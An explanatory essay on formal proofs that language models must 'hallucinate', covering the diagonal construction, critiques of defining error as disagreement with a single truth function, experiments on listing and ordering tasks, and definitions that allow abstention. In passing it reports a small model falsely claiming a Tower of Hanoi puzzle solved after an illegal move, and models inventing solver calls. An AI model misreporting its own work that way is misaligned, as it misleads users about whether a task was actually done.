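# Defining hallucination as disagreement with a formal truth function

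## How the impossibility proofs define hallucination

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. Some of what they produce is false, which researchers and users call hallucination. Since 2024, several papers have offered mathematical proofs that no language model can be completely free of hallucination, whatever its size, design or training data. Such proofs need an exact definition of hallucination, and a well-known group of them uses one that is quite different from the everyday meaning.

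Suppose the correct output for the question "In what year did the Titanic sink?" is the string "1912". One model replies "It sank in April 1912." Another replies "I don't know." Most readers would call the first reply right, the second unhelpful but honest, and neither a hallucination. Under the formal definition, both replies are errors of the kind the theorems are about, because neither is the string "1912".

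### What people usually mean

In ordinary use, "hallucination" covers false statements, statements that a given source does not support, and invented details such as a book that nobody wrote. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the source-based sense, which came first, to work on machine translation, where the word meant a translation unrelated to the original text. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any passage that the document did not support, even a true one. As models became more capable, the word came to include fluent text that is wrong about the world. These senses can conflict, as when Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then, asked where he lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summaries might call that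 a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on factual questions might not.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They want to reserve the word for wrong answers that the model gives without any sign of doubt, which excludes "I don't know". They also surveyed a small group of 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

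### The formal world

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024; later revised) defines hallucination through a single comparison between two functions. Their inputs and outputs are strings, which are finite sequences of symbols from a fixed alphabet. There are infinitely many strings, but a program can list them in a fixed order, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, so every possible input has a number.

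In the formal setting, a language model is a total computable function from strings to strings, meaning that some program calculates it and halts with an output on every input. Real models pick each next word by probability, but the formal setting includes only the final output for a given input. It leaves out architecture, parameters and prompting technique, so the results apply to every design.

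The truth is a function of the same type, which Xu and colleagues call the ground-truth function f. For every input s, the string f(s) is the only correct output. The set of all pairs (s, f(s)) is the formal world of f, so a different f gives a different formal world with its own correct answers.

Training consists of showing the model these pairs in order, first (s₀, f(s₀)), then (s₁, f(s₁)), and so on. The model's state after n pairs is hₙ, and h₀ is the untrained model. These conditions are more favorable than any real model's training, because the examples contain no mistakes and every question anyone could type eventually appears with its correct answer.

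Under Definition 4 of the paper, a model hallucinates with respect to f if for every n there is some input s on which hₙ(s) differs from f(s). *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) adopts this as the formal definition of the term, directly after a general definition of hallucination as plausible but nonfactual content. The formal definition omits plausibility, so a string of gibberish and a convincing fake biography are equally wrong under it if both differ from f(s).

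In ordinary speech a hallucination is a particular output, whereas Definition 4 describes a model's whole training history. Because the definition requires an error "for every n", a model does not hallucinate if even one of its states is right on every input, however badly the earlier states did. Xu and colleagues make this explicit in their Appendix G, where they compare their definition with online learning, a branch of learning theory that counts a learner's mistakes as examples arrive one at a time. Their example is the class of functions that return 0 on all but finitely many inputs. Suppose a model repeats the answer it saw for any input in its training data and answers 0 to everything else. It can be wrong about each exceptional input once, and after the last one has appeared in training, it is right on every input. A function in this class can have any finite number of exceptions,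 so no limit on the number of mistakes holds for the whole class, yet the model counts as hallucination-free on all of it.

Conversely, suppose a model eventually answers every question under a million characters correctly, but each of its states gets one longer string wrong. Under Definition 4, that model hallucinates at every stage of training, however long training continues. The definition is therefore more lenient than the ordinary meaning of "hallucination" in one way and far harsher in another, and it does not depend on the rate of error.

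The paper's Question 1 is whether hallucination can be eliminated, meaning that training makes the model error-free no matter which computable function f is the truth. Being error-free on one f, or on most, is not enough.

### The diagonal construction

The impossibility proof uses the diagonal argument with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are too large to list. Given a list of the models, one can construct a truth function that disagrees with the first model on the first input, the second model on the second input, and so on, so every model on the list hallucinates on at least one input.

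Each model has infinitely many states, so Xu and colleagues first put the states of all the models into a single list, g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on. They use a standard formula that puts the state of model i after n training pairs at position (i + n)(i + n + 1)/2 + n. The list begins with model 0 untrained, then model 1 untrained, then model 0 after one pair.

This example uses the digits 0 and 1 as its alphabet and lists the strings in the order 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Three states and three inputs are enough to show the method. The replies below are made up, and any others would work.

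| Model state | Input s₀ = "0" | Input s₁ = "1" | Input s₂ = "00" |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₀ (model 0, untrained) | **1** | 0 | 10 |
| g₁ (model 1, untrained) | 00 | **00** | 1 |
| g₂ (model 0, one pair seen) | 00 | 01 | **01** |
| Truth f | 00 | 01 | 10 |

The diagonal, in bold, is 1, 00, 01. Replacing each entry with the next string in the list gives the correct answers to s₀, s₁ and s₂, which are 00, 01 and 10. State g₀ outputs 1 on s₀, so it is wrong there. State g₁ is wrong on s₁ for the same reason.

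The row for g₂ shows model 0 after it has seen one training pair, which gives 00 as the right answer to s₀. The model now answers s₀ correctly, and it happens to get s₁ right as well. It still gets s₂ wrong, because the truth at s₂ is defined as whatever follows g₂'s own reply. A state further down the list might get the first thousand inputs right and would still fail at the input with its own number.

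The construction is well defined even though the models learn from f and f depends on their outputs. The state at position k was trained on at most k pairs, those for s₀ up to s₍ₖ₋₁₎, and the construction fixes those answers before it reaches sₖ. The function f is also computable, as Xu and colleagues require. To find f(sₖ), a program works out which state is at position k, trains that model on the earlier pairs, runs it on sₖ and returns the next string in the list. Every step finishes because every model on the list halts on every input.

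In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use the same setting and diagonal with an even simpler rule. They fix two outputs, a default and an alternative. At each diagonal input, the truth is the alternative if the model gave the default, and the default otherwise. They add that the argument presumes a truth function outside the list of models. This is why f has its own row in the table, which differs somewhere from every row above it.

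### The three theorems

Two of the theorems concern a computably enumerable set of models, which means a set whose members some program can list one after another. (An earlier version of the paper stated Theorem 1 more narrowly, for models that a fixed procedure can prove to halt on every input.)

- Theorem 1: for every computably enumerable set of models there exists a computable truth function f such that every state of every model in the set is wrong on at least one input.
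- Theorem 2: for every such set there exists a computable f such that every state of every model in the set is wrong on infinitely many inputs.
- Theorem 3: for every computable model there exists a computable f such that every state of that one model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The table gives the construction for Theorem 1. For Theorem 2, the truth at sₖ has to differ from the replies of all the states g₀ to gₖ, not just from the reply of gₖ. In the example, let the truth be the string that comes right after the latest of those replies in the list. The answers to s₀ and s₁ stay the same. At s₂ the three replies are 10, 1 and 01. The latest in the list is 10, so the truth becomes 11, and g₀, which was right at s₂ under the old truth, is now wrong. Each state gₖ is wrong on every input from sₖ onwards, so it can be correct on at most the first k inputs, which is much worse than being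 wrong on infinitely many.

Mohsin and colleagues' proof of this result has a slip. At input number k, they contradict the model whose number is the remainder of k divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so their construction only repeats the plain diagonal and contradicts each model on the list once. The theorem still holds, by the construction of Xu and colleagues.

Theorem 3 follows directly from Theorem 2, because a single model is a set with one member, which a program can list. It is included because Theorems 1 and 2 cannot cover all total computable models together. No program can list every total computable function, by the same diagonal argument. Given any program's list of total computable functions on the whole numbers, the function that takes i to one more than the i-th function's value at i is computable, total and missing from the list. So a single f can make every model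 on a list hallucinate, and every model hallucinates on some f, but no single computable f makes every computable model hallucinate, because f is itself a total computable function and a program that calculates it makes no mistakes about it. Xu and colleagues note under Theorem 3 that f differs from model to model.

The order of the words therefore matters. All three theorems start with the models and then construct a truth function on which those models err. The claim that every model errs on every truth function is not part of any of the theorems, and it would be false. Nor do the theorems concern a truth function f fixed in advance, such as the right answers to the questions people ask about history or medicine. Whether the proof could construct such an f is a separate question, and much of the dispute over these results is about it.

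Xu and colleagues also draw the often-repeated corollary that no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating. A model that could do so would make no errors on any computable f, which contradicts Theorem 3. Cossio takes this to mean that methods such as chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out intermediate steps, cannot fully remove hallucination. That is correct as long as "hallucination" is used as in Definition 4, where f can be any computable function.

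A later theorem in the paper applies the same mechanism to a more natural-looking question. The truth is now an ordering of strings, like a ranking of songs, and each question asks whether one string comes before another. At stage n the model has seen how the first 2n strings compare with one another, and it is asked whether string number 2n + 1 comes before string number 2n. Whether the model says yes or no, the construction then orders the two strings the other way. Paraphrase is no longer an issue, because only "yes" and "no" can be right. But the training so far has not compared these two strings, so a careful person would say that the evidence does not settle the question, and the theorem counts that reply as an error too.

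The authors were more forgiving when they tested real systems. In an experiment on orderings with GPT-4 and Llama-generation models, they also counted a model as successful if it answered "unknown" to every question about strings that the examples had left out. All five models still failed. In another experiment, they asked models to list every string of a given length and accepted a complete list from any one of three runs, in any order and with duplicates. These criteria are sensible, but they use a different definition of hallucination, one that admits several correct outputs and allows a model to decline.

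### The modelling choices

The theorems depend on six choices about how to define truth and error. Some make the result easier to prove, and at least one makes it harder.

1. Each input has exactly one right answer. Any other string is an error, including one that means the same thing. The diagonal argument itself can do without this: *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) runs it with a set of correct answers for each input, and at the diagonal input that set holds everything except the model's most probable answer.

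2. The truth is computable. This is the choice that makes the theorems harder. If no program calculated f, then no model could match f everywhere, and there would be little left to prove. Xu and colleagues show that a model can fail even where some program does return every right answer.

3. Any total computable function may be the truth. It need not resemble arithmetic, geography or any other subject. The f in the table above is an answer key to nothing anyone has asked.

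4. There are infinitely many inputs. With a longest permitted question there would be finitely many strings, training would reach the last of them, and a model that simply memorised its examples would end up free of error.

5. Every error counts, and all errors count alike. A rephrased correct answer, an "I don't know" and an invented court case are the same thing under Definition 4. Other formal definitions are narrower. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, counts only a wrong definite answer to a yes-or-no question and never counts an explicit abstention. A system that always abstains is then free of hallucination, and the question becomes how much it can safely answer.

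6. The truth is fixed and agreed. The function f takes a string and nothing else, so the date and the identity of the person asking make no difference unless the string mentions them, and there is one f for everybody. Liu and colleagues treat a fixed correct label as a special case of a wider scheme, the case in which the body of facts that serves as the reference never changes.

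## The case for a single computable truth function

Xu and colleagues made those choices, which look odd as a description of a chatbot's mistakes, because they wanted to know whether hallucination can be eliminated completely. Experiments cannot answer that, because there are infinitely many possible inputs and a tester can try only some of them. A proof could, but it needs an exact definition of a correct output, and there is no agreed formal account of what ordinary sentences mean. So Xu and colleagues used a simpler setting, where checking an answer means comparing two strings.

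Having exactly one right answer per input also connects two kinds of question that a theory of errors should cover, "What is f(s)?" and "Is it true that f(s) = t?" A model that reliably answers the yes-or-no question can answer the open one by trying every string t in order until it reaches a "yes". The search always ends because f has a value for every input. Conversely, a model that can produce f(s) can check whether t equals it. If an input had several correct outputs, this check could fail, because t could be correct without matching the output the model produced.

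The idealised model also has perfect, unlimited training data and no time limit on its answers. Computer scientists often make generous assumptions like these to prove negative results. Alan Turing's abstract machines have unlimited time and memory, so no physical computer can solve a problem that none of them can solve. The authors argue that if hallucination occurs even under the best imaginable conditions, it will also occur under worse ones.

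### From the formal world to the real one

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every real language model, in each of its training states, is a total computable function.
2. For every such model there is a computable truth function f on which every training state makes errors (Theorem 3).
3. The formal world of f is a part of the real world.
4. Therefore every real language model hallucinates in the real world, whatever its architecture, training or prompts.

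The paper proves the second premise. The first is a mild idealisation, because real models stop after a set number of words and fixing the random seed makes their output repeatable.

The third premise is crucial, and it has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the real world includes some questions with computable answers, such as the sum of the binary numbers 10 and 11. This is obviously true but does not imply the conclusion. The argument requires the strong reading, on which the real world includes the particular f that Theorem 3 supplies for the model in question. The proof constructs that f by contradicting the model's replies.

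The appeal to worse conditions also depends on this premise. A student who fails an open-book exam would also fail it without the book, but we can infer little from that about how the student would do on a different exam.

Suppose a program can write out a list of total computable functions one after another. An appendix to the paper shows that, for any such list, there is a model that becomes error-free on each function in it after finitely many examples. In the standard construction, the model goes down the list and answers with the first function that fits all the examples so far. Any wrong function ahead of the true one differs from it on some input, and the example for that input eventually rules it out. Only finitely many functions come before the true one, so the model eventually settles on it. The functions computable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps no greater than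 some fixed power of the input's length, form such a list. If all real-world truths were on it, some idealised model could be free of hallucination in the sense of Definition 4.

### Problems that are too hard for a time-limited model

The authors also have a more concrete argument, which does not need a truth function tailored to the model. They assume that all existing models run in polynomial time. A problem that takes more steps than that must produce errors on some inputs, and adding layers or training data only gives a larger polynomial-time model. Their list includes these problems:

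| Problem | What the correct answer is | Which models must fail | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing strings | Every string of length n over two letters | Polynomial-time models | There are 2ⁿ strings to write |
| Subset sum | Whether some of n given integers add up to a target | Polynomial-time models, if P ≠ NP | NP-complete |
| Boolean satisfiability (SAT) | Whether some choice of true and false for n variables makes a formula true | Polynomial-time models, if P ≠ NP | NP-complete |
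| Propositional entailment | Whether one formula is true in every case where another is | Polynomial-time models, if P ≠ NP | co-NP-complete |
| Presburger arithmetic | Whether a statement about whole numbers, using only addition and order, is provable | Models limited to about 2ⁿ steps, and so all polynomial-time models | Needs at least about 2^(2^(cn)) steps, for some constant c > 0 |
| First-order entailment | The same as propositional entailment, but with "for all" and "there exists" | Every computable model | Undecidable |

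A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer comes with evidence that a program can check quickly, such as a subset of numbers that adds up to a target. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. For co-NP-complete problems, a "no" answer comes with quickly checkable evidence instead.

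Presburger arithmetic needs no such conjecture. The theory is complete and decidable, as *Measuring the Complexity of Countable Presburger Models* (2026) explains, so a program can settle every statement in it. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that doing so takes an enormous number of steps. No program gets every case of first-order entailment right, so its truth function is not computable, and that row falls outside the formal world of the theorems.

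Satisfiability problems are this argument's best link to the real world, because people do ask questions of this kind. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) point out in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* that scheduling with limits on which tasks can overlap, packing objects into a space and solving Sudoku puzzles can all be turned into satisfiability problems.

The weakness is that these bounds describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For every n from 2 to 58, n¹⁰ is greater than 2ⁿ, so counting strings cannot rule out a complete list at those lengths for a model allowed n¹⁰ steps. NP-completeness also concerns only the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues note that modern solvers handle many large satisfiability problems efficiently, and that random formulas with three variables per clause are hardest near about 4.26 clauses per variable.

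### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu and colleagues tested five models: Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, each with 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. A model passed if it succeeded in at least one of three runs, each with a different random seed. The prompt told the models to answer directly and not to reply with a script.

One task was to list every string of a given length using an alphabet of two or three letters. The table gives the greatest length at which each model succeeded, with the number of strings in brackets.

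| Model | Letters a, b (tested up to length 7) | Letters a, b, c (tested up to length 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 (4 strings) | 1 (3 strings) |
| Llama 3 | 3 (8 strings) | 3 (27 strings) |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 (32 strings) | 3 (27 strings) |
| GPT-4 | 6 (64 strings) | 4 (81 strings) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 (64 strings) | 5 (243 strings) |

None of the five models listed all 128 strings of length 7 over two letters. The strings total only 896 characters, and the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) was 4,096 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The authors conclude that model size and context window made little difference and that the models were equally poor. Their numbers don't really support that, since GPT-4 managed lists 16 times as long as Llama 2's with two letters.

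The paper presents the failures as confirmation that polynomial-time models hallucinate on this task. But the theory does not predict failure at length 7, where the full answer is 896 characters and a time budget of n⁴ allows 2,401 steps. The length of the answer was not the obstacle for GPT-4 Turbo either. It listed all 243 strings of length 5 over a, b and c, a total of 1,215 letters, then failed the same task with x, y and z. A limit on computing time would not depend on which letters the prompt uses.

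The ban on scripts keeps the test close to the formal setting, in which only the model's own reply counts. But a few lines of code would print all 128 strings immediately, so the test measured how reliably a model can write out a long list unaided. Allowing code would move the point of failure far beyond length 7, but it would not remove the exponential bound, because any program needs at least 2ⁿ steps to print 2ⁿ strings.

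The other task used an ordering of binary numbers, written with "b" for 0, "a" for 1, and a dollar sign for "less than". The researchers gave examples covering the numbers from 0 up to 8 or 16, then asked about five random pairs in both directions. In one version, both strings appeared in the examples but the pair did not, and in the other, at least one string was new. All five models failed both versions at both sizes. They did not chain the examples together (if 0 is less than 1 and 1 is less than 2, then 0 is less than 2), and they sometimes answered "unknown" to a statement and "true" to its reverse.

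The theorem about orderings does not predict this either, because it sets the truth at each stage to the opposite of what the model has just answered. In the experiment, the truth was a disguised numerical order, the same for every model. When both strings were in the examples, chaining the examples together gave the answer.

A third experiment, in the appendix on what models can learn, makes the results even weaker evidence for the theory. The task was to return the first, second or fifth character of a string, which the authors present as a task that some models can learn perfectly. They gave the models five examples with 16-character strings, then tested them on strings of up to 1,024 characters. The models did well on the first character, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could not return the fifth character even of 16-character strings, and every model failed at this for strings of 256 characters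 or more. The authors suggest that the training data contained too little counting and indexing, or that the models had not reached their theoretical limits. Either explanation would equally explain the failures at listing and ordering.

### What newer models do

These models are more than two years old. Neither task seems to have a published rerun on newer models, but researchers have tested several similar tasks.

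In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks take 127, almost as many as the 128 strings. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without a separate reasoning phase, made an illegal move at move 23 but still claimed at the end that the puzzle was solved. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that larger reasoning models also failed as the number of disks grew, at about the same number even when the prompt contained the algorithm. One of them made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the 50th with twelve. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes much of this to models cutting their answers short, sometimes explaining that the full list would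 be too long.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, then solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used a separate model call for each move, gave it only the information that move required, and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose a call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. The vote then picks the right move with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). With p = 0.99 and k = 4, it picks a wrong move about once in 96 million moves, so the whole solution has roughly a 1% chance of containing an error. Relatively small models without a reasoning phase were sufficient. So at least some failures on long, simple answers are slips that repetition and outside bookkeeping can correct, rather than limits on what a model can compute.

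Without that kind of help, even simple exhaustive tasks remain difficult. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a sequence. The median model lost count at 50 items and the best at 627. Turning on reasoning did not change the median among the 77 models that allow both settings. Dai and Fan also asked two models to copy such a sequence word for word, and both failed after a few hundred items. Listing 128 different strings is probably easier, because in a fixed order each string determines the next, and Dai and Fan found that models can go much further when they can write down their progress.

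Models can omit answers even when the list is short. In one test, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gives a model 15 English words and a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The model either lists all the words that fit or judges each word separately. The paper reports a gap between judging and listing across four tasks with mechanically checkable answers and six model families or generations. Complexity theory cannot explain why a model would miss a word when choosing from only 15. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that a model with no fixed order to follow has no principled way to tell when its list is complete.

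Results on satisfiability fit the authors' table better. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5. When every clause of a formula had two variables, a problem that fast methods can solve, several reasoning models did very well even with more than 50 variables. With three variables per clause, which makes the problem NP-complete, the models had very limited ability above 25 variables, and many tended to call every formula satisfiable. GPT-5 did well on small formulas and worse on larger ones. But the researchers checked formulas with 75 variables using an ordinary solver, so 25 variables is far from any theoretical barrier.

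Tools help a great deal with such problems, though not every model benefits. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 329 combinatorial problems, with and without Python and solver software. With tools, GPT-5.5 rose from 66.9% to 80.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran without extended reasoning, rose from 18.5% to 70.5%. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B fell slightly, from 39.5% to 36.5%. These scores understate general ability because the benchmark includes only problems that at least one leading model had failed. Without real tools, some failures are also hallucinations in the everyday sense. In *SATQuest* (2025), models facing very complex problems often invented calls to a solver.

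### The limits that the authors concede

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a deterministic truth and so offers little insight into probabilities. It also leaves out errors on problems within a model's computational reach, such as a wrong date learned from bad training data. These are probably most of the errors people complain about.

A more important concession concerns retrieval. The models in Theorem 3 learn about f only from training pairs, and the construction no longer works if a model can look up f(s) in a database before it replies. The paper acknowledges that Theorem 3 does not apply to such systems, though it calls it an open problem whether the approach scales to real tasks.

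The paper extends this exemption to code interpreters and calculators, which seems too generous. A calculator contains no information about an arbitrary f, and a model together with a calculator is just another computable function, to which the theorem applies. The paper uses the same reasoning for ensembles, groups of models that answer jointly, which it treats as a single model still subject to Theorem 3.

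They also note that a model that never answers never hallucinates. A model may reply "I don't know" to any number of questions, but once it answers one outside its training data, the proof can define the truth to contradict that answer. The remark is sensible, but it does not fit Definition 4, which makes no exception for "I don't know".

Their most careful conclusion takes some of this into account, since it covers only models that learn solely from input-output pairs and that people use as general problem solvers. In answering Question 1, they drop both conditions and say that hallucination cannot be eliminated in the real world. The broad claim covers an airline chatbot that only looks up fares in a database, but the careful one does not.

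## The case for several acceptable answers

Even the careful version of the conclusion assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025; not the Xu of Xu and colleagues) objects that several sentences can share one meaning and one sentence can have several. "It sank in 1912" and "The ship went down in 1912" mean the same thing, so a definition that accepts only one of them does not measure truth. "How old is Paris?" might be about a city or a person, and a good reply could answer either question or ask which one the speaker means. He also objects to treating "I don't know" simply as a wrong answer.

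He illustrates the complaint with an invented dialogue. A tester asks a model for 1 + 1. The model says 2, but the tester insists on 3 and trains the model on that. The model then says 3, the tester insists on 4, and so on, until the model says "I don't know" and the tester rejects that too. The dialogue somewhat exaggerates the unfairness of the theorems, because the diagonal construction fixes the answer to each input once and never revises it, so a model that has seen the answer can repeat it safely. But Definition 4 does reject "I don't know", as the tester does.

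### A set of correct outputs for each input

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single correct string with a set. An acceptable-output map F assigns each input s a set F(s) of correct outputs, and a model h hallucinates on s if h(s) is not in F(s). The older definition is the special case where every set has one member. For the Titanic question, F(s) might contain "1912", "It sank in April 1912" and thousands of other answers.

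Unlike Definition 4, this definition applies to a single output, as the ordinary word "hallucination" does. It also does not require F to be computable, because Suzuki and colleagues see no guarantee that the real acceptable answers follow a computable rule. The definition leaves open what belongs in the sets, including whether "I don't know" is in F(s) for the Titanic question, and much depends on that choice.

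If F(s) were empty, hallucination would be unavoidable for a trivial reason, so Suzuki and colleagues assume that F(s) always has at least one member. This assumption can hold even for questions that seem to have no correct answer. Their example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. ZFC, the most widely used axioms of set theory, can neither prove nor disprove it (assuming that the axioms are consistent). A plain "yes" or "no" would go beyond what the axioms support. But "It can be neither proved nor disproved under ZFC" is true and answers the question well, so Suzuki and colleagues count it as correct.

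Unlike "I don't know", that reply makes a claim, and the same words would be a wrong answer to "Is 7 a prime number?"

An acceptable-output map also works for impossible requests. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* gives the example "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating", and treats a refusal as a failure to complete the task. Any sentence the model produces is one it can generate, so no sentence meets the request. F(s) can include the reply that the request is impossible.

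Accepting "that is undecidable" as an answer does not work for every undecidable problem. No program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. But each particular program either stops or runs forever, and "that is undecidable" is not a correct answer about one of them, because undecidability is a property of the whole family of questions. The set of acceptable answers for each question contains a correct answer, but no program can find it every time.

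### One map on which every model fails

The impossibility result still holds when several answers are allowed. In Theorem 8, Suzuki and colleagues state that there is an acceptable-output map, with at least one acceptable output for every input, for which every computable model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. A single map can work for all models because no program can compute it, whereas Xu and colleagues needed different truth functions for different models.

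The proof applies the construction behind Xu and colleagues' Theorem 2 to a list of all computable models, h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. The correct answer to input sᵢ differs from the replies that h₁ through hᵢ give, so hₖ is wrong on sₖ and on every later input.

Every set of acceptable answers in this proof has exactly one member, although the definition allows more, so the theorem does not yet resolve the objection about paraphrase. In any realistic map, a set that contains a correct answer would also contain all its rewordings.

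A small change to the proof lets every wording of the correct answer count as correct. It sorts the strings into groups with the same meaning and requires F(s) to consist of whole groups. At input sᵢ, the models h₁ to hᵢ give at most i different replies, which belong to at most i groups. If there are infinitely many groups, at least one contains none of these replies, and the construction makes that group the acceptable set. Each model hₖ is therefore still wrong on sₖ and on every later input.

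A yes-or-no question has only two groups of equivalent answers, so if two models answer differently, no answer contradicts both. In that case the construction contradicts one model per input, going through h₁, then h₁ and h₂, then h₁, h₂ and h₃, and so on. It returns to each model infinitely often, so each model errs infinitely often. Accepting every way of saying "yes" or "no" is therefore not enough to prevent hallucination.

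### What the diagonal proof needs

In that argument the groups never overlap, so a reply that is right under one truth is wrong under another, but real answers can be right under several. "It sank in the 1910s" is true if the year was 1912 and also if it was 1915. "It sank in the twentieth century" is true for many more years. "It either sank in 1912 or it did not" is true whatever happened, so it is always acceptable if acceptable just means true.

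We can use the diagonal construction to work out how much overlap the proof allows. A truth map is admissible if the definition allows it to be the real one. Xu and colleagues treat every computable function as admissible. The proof that every model fails on some admissible map requires two conditions.

1. There is no universal answer. This means that no computable rule gives, for every input, an output that is acceptable under every admissible map. In the formal setting such a rule would itself be a language model, and it would never hallucinate, whichever map was the true one. Training can also teach a model the answers to any finite number of questions, so there must be no rule that succeeds on all but finitely many inputs either.

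2. The acceptable sets at different inputs are free to vary independently. Suppose that there are only two admissible maps. Under one, the right answer to every question is "left", and under the other it is "right". No reply is safe under both, so there is no universal answer. Yet one training example reveals which map is the true one, and the model can be right from then on.

The construction works only if the truth function is free to vary on infinitely many inputs at once. It fails for the functions that return 0 on all but finitely many inputs, all of which a single model can learn. After any finite number of examples, the next answer could still be 0 or something else, so the construction can contradict the model at the next input, and at the one after that. But it cannot continue forever, because the function would then have infinitely many exceptions and fall outside this class.

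If both conditions hold, the proof works by handling the model states one at a time. For each state, it first fixes the answers to the questions in the state's training examples, then finds an input whose answer is still open and on which the state's reply is not safe. Such an input must exist, because otherwise the state would be a universal answer with only finitely many exceptions. The proof then gives that input an acceptable set that leaves out the reply, which independence allows. Every state therefore errs on at least one input.

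Familiar subjects often meet only half of the independence condition. Birthdays are independent, since nobody can work out one person's from another's, but there are only finitely many people. There are infinitely many sums, but their answers all follow from a few rules. In an example from Bowen Xu, a system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should not say "I don't know" when asked for 1 × 2.

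### A model that only says "I don't know"

Abstention is the simplest test of whether there is a universal answer. Suppose that "I don't know" is in F(s) for every input s and every admissible map F. Let h be the model that always replies "I don't know". Then h is computable and never hallucinates, whichever admissible map is the truth, and it needs no training. Theorem 8 and any version of Theorem 3 are therefore false for maps of this kind.

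Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same observation at the start of their analysis of training in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They also mention a second model that makes no errors, which repeats passages from an error-free training text. That model avoids errors only because the simplest version of their setting has no questions. When there is a question, a true sentence about something else is not an acceptable answer.

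In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the same research, OpenAI says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models "can abstain when uncertain". OpenAI disagrees with Xu and colleagues about the definition of hallucination, not about a theorem. Definition 4 counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, and OpenAI does not.

Now suppose that neither "I don't know" nor any rewording of it is ever acceptable. A model that always abstains is then wrong on every input. If a model gives any other reply, the construction can choose an acceptable set that omits that reply, so no answer is universal and the proof works again. But to keep the theorem, one must also exclude every other reply that avoids error only by giving no information, including tautologies such as "It either sank in 1912 or it did not" and replies that make no claim, such as "That is a fascinating question".

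*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* rules out only one reply at each model's own input. Since the list of models includes one that always abstains, the proof needs a question to which every string except "I don't know" is a correct answer. This is mathematically valid, but it is hard to think of such a question.

Excluding empty replies adds a demand for usefulness to the demand for truth, which is reasonable when describing a good assistant. But "I don't know" is not a false statement about the Titanic, and it is a true statement about the model if the model does not know. A definition that counts it as an error treats unhelpful replies and false ones as the same failure. Kalai and colleagues criticise exams and AI benchmarks for doing this. Many of them give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, which rewards guessing because a guess never scores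 worse than an admission of ignorance.

Xu and colleagues openly accept the demand for usefulness, since their reply to the objection about abstention covers only models that eventually answer some unseen question. Contradicting that answer shows that a model can be wrong when it goes beyond its data, but not that it hallucinates under Definition 4, which requires an error in every training state. A model could make one guess before any training, then repeat the answers it has seen and say "I don't know" to everything else. If "I don't know" is acceptable, every state after the first is free of error, whatever the truth is. The model therefore does not hallucinate under Definition 4, even though it has answered an unseen question, as the reply requires.

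A model that answers only the questions it has seen in training does even better. After n examples it answers n questions correctly and declines the rest. In the formal world every question eventually appears in training, so the model will in time answer any given question, without ever making a mistake. It is useful in the way a database is. For the theorem to hold when models may abstain, "useful" has to mean that the model, in every state, answers at least one question it has not seen.

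Bowen Xu also wants this kind of usefulness, and rejects a machine that answers only what it has memorised. He concludes that errors of generalisation are inevitable, citing David Hume's 1748 argument that no amount of past experience makes predictions infallible. On this reading, the theorem means that no model can go beyond its evidence and be guaranteed to be right. That is correct, but much less surprising than the claim that hallucination is inevitable.

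### Questions that a model is required to answer

Imamura treats abstention as acceptable and asks which questions a system that is never wrong can be required to answer. Some of these requirements are impossible to meet, even though abstaining is never an error.

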